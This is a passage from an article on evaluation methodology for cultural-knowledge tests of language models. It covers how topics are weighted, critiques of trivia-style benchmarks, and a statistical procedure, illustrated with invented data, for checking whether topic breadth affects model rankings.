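| Sport | 0.5% | Four countries, 0% | Brazil, 2.4% |

The ninth country is Germany, and "Other" accounts for the remaining 2.9%. The average does not cover Africa. Cameroon and Nigeria were in the original survey but not in this analysis. According to the survey's report, African respondents often named arts, cultural events and languages.

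Comparisons between countries still need a common set of weights. If model A had the same three accuracies everywhere, it would score 65.5% with the French weights and 58.0% with the Indonesian ones.

Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues found that the models' emphasis was spread much more evenly over the facets than people's was. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less closely for countries culturally further from the United States, according to an existing index of cultural distance. Gemini showed no significant trend. GPT-4o matched best for France, Italy and Mexico, Gemini matched best for the other six countries, and Claude matched worst overall.

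The models also made very similar errors, measured as the model's share for a facet minus the survey's share. Across all countries and facets, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.968 and 0.977. Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues take this as evidence of a cultural bias that the models share because of how developers train them, and compare it to a tourist's view of a country. Agreement was lower for some individual facets, and lowest for events, at 0.35.

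### Is architecture really 45% of what matters?

The 45% figure probably reflects the survey method as much as people's priorities. The question mentioned "artifacts" first, which may have led people to think of objects and monuments. The architecture category was also broad. It included answers such as "Shrines and temples", although someone who gives that answer may care more about worship than about buildings. There was no category for history, so the Berlin Wall counted as architecture.

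A bigger problem is that the sorting model apparently gave each person's answer only one label. It was instructed to choose the single best category, although some examples in the paper have several labels. The published percentages are consistent with one label per answer. France's 35.69%, for example, is 182 of the 510 people surveyed there, and the other countries' figures also correspond to whole numbers of respondents.

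If so, someone who named the Eiffel Tower, good food and traditional festivals probably added one to the count for architecture and nothing to the counts for cuisine or events. This could also explain why sport has no weight in India or Italy. The researchers checked 258 labelled answers and judged 97% of the labels accurate, but this check doesn't detect missing labels. "Architecture" is an accurate label for an answer that names the Eiffel Tower, even if the answer also mentions food.

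A model's reply, in contrast, could have a label for every facet it mentioned. A long reply that mentions all 11 facets gives each a share of about 9%, even if three quarters of the text is about buildings. This would make the models look more even-handed than people, whatever the models' priorities were. The prompts also differed. People described what mattered in their culture, but only about a fifth of the templates for the models mentioned culture, and most of the rest asked for a general description of the country.

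These differences can explain much of the error correlation. If all three models give each facet about 9%, all three will be about 36 points too low on architecture and too high on most other facets, because the researchers subtract the same survey figures each time. Even if each model's shares differed from an even split by about 2 points, randomly and independently of the other models, their errors would correlate at about 0.97 with the average weights above. Correlating the models' own shares, before subtracting the survey figures, would better test whether they have a common bias.

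The trend with distance from the United States may have a similar cause. One of the study's measures of fit is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shares have the same proportions. A reply that covered all 11 facets equally would score 0.68 for France but 0.50 for Japan, because more of the Japanese answers were classified under architecture. With nine countries, a few differences like this could produce a trend or hide one.

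A study of values, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), found quite different priorities. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore chose topics and situations that they considered realistic, important and distinctive in their culture. Family, education, work and personal life choices were among the most popular of the 15 topics, while arts and traditions, the environment and religion had smaller shares. Religion's share was about 2 percentage points higher in Singapore than the average for the four countries.

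This method also influenced the answers. Every situation required a judgement about values, so people had little chance to choose a famous palace. They also worked on different topics in different rounds, which probably made the shares more even. Even so, the results are a good reason not to use the architecture-heavy weights for a test of values. For a test of knowledge, a better survey would ask about importance without mentioning artifacts and record every topic in each answer.

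### Does a longer list only add more trivia?

All these ways of setting weights assume that a culture can be divided into countable topics. AlKhamissi and colleagues draw on a long tradition of anthropologists who disagree. Franz Boas argued in the early twentieth century against treating cultures as lists of traits, and Clifford Geertz later called for "thick description", the detailed interpretation of what people's actions mean to them. A model can know that people bow in Japan without understanding what a particular bow means between two colleagues. Adding funerals and greetings to a food test would test recall of more facts, but not that kind of understanding.

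*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a survey of research, describes the same problem as a "trivia-centered" approach to culture. It argues that a model's cultural failures often show most clearly when it has to act in a realistic situation. On this view, a test of isolated facts can miss these failures however many topics it covers.

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that using the same topic headings for every country imposes an outsider's view, and that the resulting questions tend to be about famous works, encyclopedic facts or things that tourists notice. For their own test of Portuguese culture, they asked nine Portuguese-speaking students to write questions without giving them a topic list or a definition of culture. The questions could not mention Portugal and had to have short factual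 answers that anyone who grew up there would know. The test therefore measures knowledge, although the researchers call it a test of alignment.

They compared the resulting 327 questions with 232 questions in the style of BLEnD. The table shows the results for Llama 70B and for Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama with further training in Portuguese. In the second and fourth rows, the prompt included an instruction to assume a Portuguese context.

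| Test | Gervásio 70B | Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New test | 39.8% | 25.7% |
| New test, with context | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| BLEnD-style test | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| BLEnD-style test, with context | 53.5% | 51.3% |

Branco and colleagues conclude that the new test is better at identifying a model that specialises in Portuguese culture. But Gervásio's 14-point lead disappears when both models are told which country the questions are about. The lead therefore seems to come from Gervásio answering for Portugal by default, which is useful for Portuguese users but isn't greater knowledge of the culture. The new test does separate models in general more clearly. With the context supplied, the seven models' scores span 50 points, compared with 24 on the BLEnD-style test.

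Removing the topic list didn't eliminate trivia questions. The guidelines' examples of good questions include the name of the first king and the year of the republican revolution. The need for short, indisputable answers seems to push contributors towards such facts even when they can choose any subject. The nine contributors were aged 19 to 25, so the range of topics they chose may also be fairly narrow.

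The main argument for countable topics is that they make comparison possible. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that surveys and similar methods can compare many populations and models, though they lose nuance. A written interpretation of how a model handles one Portuguese funeral may reveal more than 50 questions about funerals, but it is hard to repeat for ten models and 40 countries. An explicit list of topics also lets critics point out what is missing.

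Test writers can try to combine the two approaches. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) had ten models judge behaviour in described situations and explain their judgements in a few sentences. GPT-5 scored the explanations, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.81. Every model scored between 0.40 and 0.55 out of 1 on whether its explanations covered the main parts of the relevant social rule. This method is closer to testing competence than asking for the name of a dish is, and it still produces numbers that researchers can compare.

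Scoring deeper qualities doesn't remove the problem of weights. Vo and Koyejo scored a different quality on each of four datasets, including the interpretation of cultural symbols on one and the coherence of the explanation on another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.54 on symbols and 0.30 on coherence, so an average of these scores would depend on how much each dataset counted.

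## How can one test whether breadth matters for a given evaluation?

The most direct method is to build narrow and broad tests of the same length from one bank of questions, then see which better predicts how models do on topics outside both tests. The example in this section uses invented data for 20 models and 12 topics, with 50 questions per topic, all about factual knowledge of one country. The same procedure works for values if models are scored on how close their answers are to people's answers instead of on accuracy.

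### Fix the claim and the topic list

A researcher should first write down the conclusion the test is meant to support, because each kind of claim calls for a different calculation.

| Claim | What to calculate for each draw of topics | Sign that breadth matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score level: "A gets 62% right" | The model's average score | The average varies between draws by more than question noise would produce |
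| Rank order: "A knows more than B" | The correlation between this ranking of the models and one from other topics | The correlation rises as the draws include more topics |
| Comparison of cultures: "A knows Greece better than Ethiopia" | The gap between the two cultures | The gap changes size or direction between draws |

The next step is to list every topic the claim covers, including any that have no questions yet. If the final test will include all of them, topic is a fixed facet, and the results don't need to be extrapolated to other topics. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of questions like them. Estimates of the second have wider uncertainty intervals, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed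 set but not on the population.

### Build a balanced bank

The question bank needs the same number of questions on every topic and, if the claim compares cultures, on every topic within each culture. One way to get this is to sort existing questions by topic and draw the same number from each. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*. They used a language model to sort 7,906 exam questions into 11 topics, and a clinician who checked the sorting found 1% of the labels wrong. They then drew 100 questions per topic.

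They then used factor analysis to remove questions that didn't seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic. This left 645 of the 1,100 questions, including only 31 on communication skills. Such screening is risky for a cultural test because it would remove a question about a custom that the generally stronger models get wrong, even if everyone in the country knows the custom. It would also leave the question bank unbalanced across topics again.

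Topics need to match in format and authorship as well as in number of questions. If all the food questions are multiple choice and all the family questions need short answers, no analysis can separate skill at the format from knowledge of the topic. Ideally, every writer contributes to every topic, and every topic has the same mix of formats and question lengths. The researcher can then check whether models' relative scores depend on the writer or the format.

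Translated questions need another check, since translation can make one question much harder without affecting the rest. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for this in translated academic and mathematics tests. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as a baseline, then looked for other questions that were harder or easier in a language than the baseline predicted. They traced much of the instability between languages to particular questions. The same method could check cultural questions that appear in several languages, but not different questions about different countries.

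### Compare narrow and broad tests of equal length

For a claim about rank order, the procedure is:

1. Draw $k$ topics at random and take 48 questions from them, divided equally. With one topic, all 48 come from it. With six, each supplies eight.
2. Rank the 20 models on these 48 questions.
3. Draw six of the remaining topics and rank the models on all 300 of their questions.
4. Correlate the two rankings.
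5. Repeat about 1,000 times for each value of $k$, and plot the average correlation against $k$.

The second ranking always uses six topics so that it is equally dependable for every $k$. If it used all the remaining topics, it would be based on 11 topics when $k$ is 1 but only six when $k$ is 6.

The table shows the expected average correlations in the invented example, using the larger and smaller model-by-topic interactions from the earlier 600-question example. These are ordinary correlations, and rank correlations would be slightly lower. The last column is a prediction for 600-question tests, because this bank has too few questions on any one topic to build a test that long.

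| Topics drawn | 48 questions, larger interaction | 48 questions, smaller interaction | 600 questions, larger interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

With the smaller interaction, the curve is flat, so breadth makes no visible difference. With the larger one, the curve rises by only 0.05 for 48-question tests, because most of their error comes from having so few questions. For a 600-question test, the difference is 0.12. A nearly flat curve from short tests therefore doesn't show that a long test can be narrow. The researcher has to either write several hundred questions for at least a few topics or estimate the effect from the variances, as described below.

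These correlations also understate how closely each test matches the models' true order, because the ranking it is compared with also contains errors. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of methods for making predictions from tables that contain text, estimates both kinds of agreement from separate subsets of its 108 tables. Two benchmarks of that size would have a Kendall's tau (another measure of rank agreement) of about 0.90, meaning that they would order about 5% of pairs of methods differently. Between one such benchmark and the ranking from an unlimited number of tables, the estimated tau is about 0.93, which corresponds to about 3.5% of pairs.

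### Find out how much of the disagreement is question noise

As with the GYROval themes, a low correlation between food and family may come mostly from having few questions. To find out, the researcher splits one topic's 50 questions at random into two sets of 25, ranks the models on each set, and correlates the two rankings. The researcher then does the same with 25 questions from one topic and 25 from another, and averages the within-topic and between-topic correlations separately over many splits and topics.

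In the invented example, the average correlation is 0.43 within a topic and 0.29 between topics, so most of the gap between 0.29 and a perfect correlation of 1 is noise. Dividing 0.29 by 0.43 gives 0.67, the generalizability coefficient a one-topic test would approach with unlimited questions. The noise lowers both correlations by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio. With the smaller interaction, the correlations are 0.34 and 0.33, and the ratio is about 0.95.

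Shuffling questions between topics, as Didenko and colleagues did with themes, can show whether the difference between the two averages is larger than chance would produce. *STRABLE* uses a simpler version. For each of eight fields, such as food or education, the researchers compared the ranking from that field with the full ranking, then did the same for 200 random sets with the same number of tables. Only the food ranking, which came from six tables, agreed less with the full ranking (tau = 0.27) than nearly all of its random sets did.

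Even that could be luck, because if fields made no difference, there would still be a nearly one in five chance that at least one of eight fell below a 95% band. A researcher who tests every topic separately should allow for the number of topics.

Features other than subject matter may also affect rankings. In *STRABLE*, the rankings from the tables with the shortest and longest text were almost uncorrelated (tau of about 0.09). A cultural test might similarly compare short questions with long scenarios, or famous customs with obscure ones. If one of these features changes the ranking more than the subject does, covering a range of that feature is more urgent than adding topics.

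When an evaluation compares cultures, one can test the gap between their scores instead of the ranking, and a single model is enough. Suppose a model scores 6 points higher on Greece than on Ethiopia on average, but the gap has a standard deviation of 12 points across 12 topics. The 95% interval for the average gap then runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the model may not do better on Greece. With 50 questions per topic for each country and accuracy around 60%, noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 10 points. The real variation between topics therefore has a standard deviation of only about 7 points. If many more questions on the same 12 topics removed the noise and left the average at 6 points, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 10, so adding questions would help here as much as adding topics.

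### Estimate the variances

The generalizability formula needs three variances, which the researcher can work out from the spread of scores in the bank. With equal numbers of questions, the calculation takes three steps:

1. After allowing for each question's difficulty and each model's accuracy on the topic, the remaining variance of single answers is 0.20. This is $V_{\text{noise}}$.
2. A model's score on a topic differs from what its overall score and the topic's difficulty would predict. The variance of these differences is 0.0060. Noise contributes 0.20/50 = 0.0040 of it, which leaves 0.0020 for $V_{\text{model}\times\text{topic}}$.
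3. The variance of the models' overall scores is 0.0045. The interaction contributes 0.0020/12 and the noise 0.20/600, together about 0.0005, which leaves 0.0040 for $V_{\text{model}}$.

The second step matters most for interpreting a table of scores by topic. The true differences have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, but noise raises the observed figure to nearly 8, which makes models' strengths in particular topics look larger than they are.

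In practice, a mixed model does all this at once. It is a regression that estimates how much each source contributes to the variation. Kishore uses the R package lme4, and the equivalent command for a cultural test is:

```
lmer(correct ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|topic) +
       (1|model:topic) + (1|item), data = answers)
```

The data have one row per answer, 12,000 in the example, and every question needs its own label. The four terms in brackets estimate the differences between models, the difficulty of topics, the interaction and the difficulty of questions, and the remaining variation is noise. A mixed model also works with missing data. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings in a simulated dataset, no variance changed by more than 0.001.

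This command treats right and wrong answers as the numbers 1 and 0, which works less well when scores are close to 0% or 100%. A logistic version suits such data better, but its variances are on a different scale and don't fit directly into the generalizability formula. NIST applied generalized mixed models, which include the logistic version, to 22 language models. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did but required more assumptions about the questions.

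An estimated interaction variance can be negative if the noise is larger than the differences in the second step, which suggests that the interaction is small or badly measured. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) shows a standard way to handle this, which is to keep the negative value while calculating the other variances and then report it as zero.

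The estimates need intervals, particularly when there are few models. In the example, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 0.0010 to 0.0033. This excludes zero, but it probably wouldn't if the true value were 0.0002. The variance between models is less certain, with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0091, because it is estimated from 20 overall scores. The coefficient for the full test is 0.89, with an interval from about 0.80 to 0.95.

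Anand therefore prefers to report the minimum detectable difference, which doesn't depend on the variance between models. In the notation used here, it is

$$1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{topic}}}{k}+\frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{kn}\right)}.$$

Two equally good models would differ by more than this threshold only 5% of the time. For the full invented test, the threshold is 6.2 points, with an interval from 5.7 to 6.9. It is easier to use than a coefficient because readers can compare it with the gap between two models' scores. But a true gap of exactly this size would go undetected about half the time.

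### Choose the numbers of topics and questions

Breadth makes the overall score more dependable but the score for each topic less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual standard error for right-or-wrong questions as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. At 60% accuracy, the margin is about 21 points with 20 questions and 10 points with 100.

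The table applies both formulas to 600 questions with the larger interaction.

| Topics | Questions per topic | Detectable difference in overall scores | Margin for one topic, at 60% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600 | 13 points | ±4 points |
| 6 | 100 | 7 points | ±10 points |
| 12 | 50 | 6 points | ±14 points |
| 30 | 20 | 5.5 points | ±21 points |

Going from 12 topics to 30 hardly improves the comparison of overall scores, but it widens the margin of error for each topic by half. A developer who wants to find a model's weak subjects would do better with 6 or 12 topics. Someone who only wants an overall ranking could use 30 if the extra topics were easy to add.

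They often aren't, and survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If $c_{\text{topic}}$ is the cost of setting up a topic and $c_{\text{item}}$ the cost of each question, the most efficient number of questions per topic is

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{topic}}}{c_{\text{item}}}\times\frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{V_{\text{model}\times\text{topic}}}}.$$

In the example, noise is 100 times as large as the interaction. If setting up a topic costs as much as 25 questions, the best number of questions per topic is 50. With the smaller interaction, the best number is about 158, so the same budget should go to fewer topics with more questions each. The formula minimises error in the ranking only, so a researcher who also needs dependable scores by topic should treat the answer as a minimum.

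The usual margin of error can fail for topics with few questions. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a margin of zero. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 20 right out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

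### Signs that the comparison has gone wrong

A subset of topics will agree with the full test partly because its questions are in both, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment with sets of values. In the invented example, the scores from six topics correlate at 0.95 with those from all 12, but at only 0.80 with those from the other six. If high agreement drops sharply when the researcher removes the shared questions, the overlap was inflating it. *STRABLE* also compares subsets with a full set that contains them, but its random subsets have the same overlap, so comparing the other subsets with the random ones is fair.

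Choosing topics and testing them on the same models causes a similar problem. If a researcher uses 20 models to find the three topics that best reproduce the full ranking, those topics will seem to work better for these models than for new ones. Dhar and colleagues measured this effect when selecting questions rather than topics. With their most elaborate method for choosing half of a multilingual academic test, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.764 for the models used to choose the questions and 0.691 for models held back.

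Repeating the draw 1,000 times smooths the curve but doesn't make up for having too few models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 with 15 models when the true correlation is near zero, and cites advice to use at least ten. With 20 models, the error would be about 0.23. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) keeps it below about 0.1 by using more than 100 shared models for each pair of benchmarks. Averaging over topics helps somewhat, but a difference of 0.05 between narrow and broad tests will still be hard to establish with 20 models.

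*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies how test conditions affect measures of models' safety, includes an analysis of five models on four benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, which suggests that the choice of benchmark matters a lot. But five models were too few to settle the question, since the reliability coefficients in three alternative versions of the analysis were 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, and every interval included zero.

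A study may also include fewer distinct models than it lists. Two of the 20 models that Didenko and colleagues tested gave identical results on all 214 scenarios they had both answered, so the study effectively had 19. Such a pair always stays together in the ranking, which makes the ranking look more stable. Models that are too similar in ability make it look less stable. When Anand kept only ten recent leading models, differences between models fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the total variance on three of four question sets. The models in the study should therefore resemble the ones a reader will want to compare.

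A topic that every model passes can look like evidence that breadth matters. If all 20 models score between 96% and 100% on greetings, their order on that topic is mostly luck, so greetings will correlate poorly with every other topic. One can detect this by checking whether scores on two halves of the greetings questions also correlate poorly with each other. Harder questions may fix the problem, but dropping the topic lowers the average score and makes the models look less knowledgeable than they are.

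Some test writers keep only questions on which models differ. In a small pilot, Anand increased the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958 this way. This is useful for ranking models, but the resulting test contains only questions that separate them and may leave out much of what people in the culture consider basic.

Mislabelled questions mix topics together and hide real differences between them. If a fifth of the labels in the invented example were wrong at random, the interaction would appear to be about 0.0012 instead of 0.0020. An error rate of 1%, as in the medical test, would make almost no difference. Scores alone aren't enough to detect mislabelling, because correct labels on topics that don't matter would give much the same result. When a model assigns the labels, people should therefore relabel a sample without seeing the model's labels.

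The result can depend on how finely the topics are split. If breakfast, lunch and dinner count as separate topics, food can end up on both sides of the comparison and raise the correlation. A researcher can check this by repeating the comparison with broader groups and holding out each group as a whole. If the correlation drops, the original list had fewer distinct topics than entries.

The bootstrap, a common way to get an interval, repeatedly draws questions from the bank with replacement. For rankings, this adds noise and makes agreement look too low. Didenko and colleagues found an agreement of 0.747 between themes when they combined their two scales, but their bootstrap interval ran from 0.514 to 0.705, entirely below that estimate. Leaving out each model in turn, then each topic, is a simple additional check on whether a single model or topic is responsible for the result.

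### Report the results and register the plan

Uncertainty is often missing from published results. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A report on a cultural test should give:

- the claim and the full topic list, including topics the test leaves out;
- the number of questions for each topic and culture, and who wrote and labelled them;
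- every model's score on every topic, with an interval;
- the topic weights, the reason for them, and whether equal weights would change the order of the models;
- the overall scores, with intervals that allow for the grouping of questions by topic;
- the three variances, the coefficient and the minimum detectable difference;
- the curve for narrow and broad tests, with the within-topic correlation beside it.

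Miller suggests reporting the numbers of questions and groups next to each score. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, uses question-level results to calculate confidence intervals that account for grouping, and confidence intervals for the question-by-question difference between two models. With only a dozen topics, intervals that account for grouping also need the correction Anglin describes for small numbers of groups.

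Publishing each model's answer to each question is more useful than any of these figures because it lets other researchers apply different weights, regroup the topics or repeat the comparison.

Registering the plan in advance is useful because a researcher can otherwise decide after seeing the results which models to include, whether to merge two topics, which correlation to use and how large a benefit counts as important. Researchers also have a reason to find that breadth matters if they have paid for a 12-topic test, or that it doesn't if they already have a good food test. The plan should therefore specify the topic list, the models, the values of $k$ and a threshold. For example, one topic might count as enough if the ratio of between-topic to within-topic correlation is above 0.9 and its interval stays above 0.8.

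*RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI can predict the effects of changes in a company, shows how a threshold set in advance helps readers judge a result. The researchers first set five criteria for agreement between the benchmark's ranking of 12 models and a ranking based on real changes. The correlation was 0.92. Without two changes at US banks it fell to 0.73, which still met the criterion.

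Researchers can't anticipate everything in their plan, such as a topic that every model passes. They should be free to depart from the plan, provided they also report the planned result and identify the change. *RehearsalBench* includes a sixth check, labeled as a later addition.
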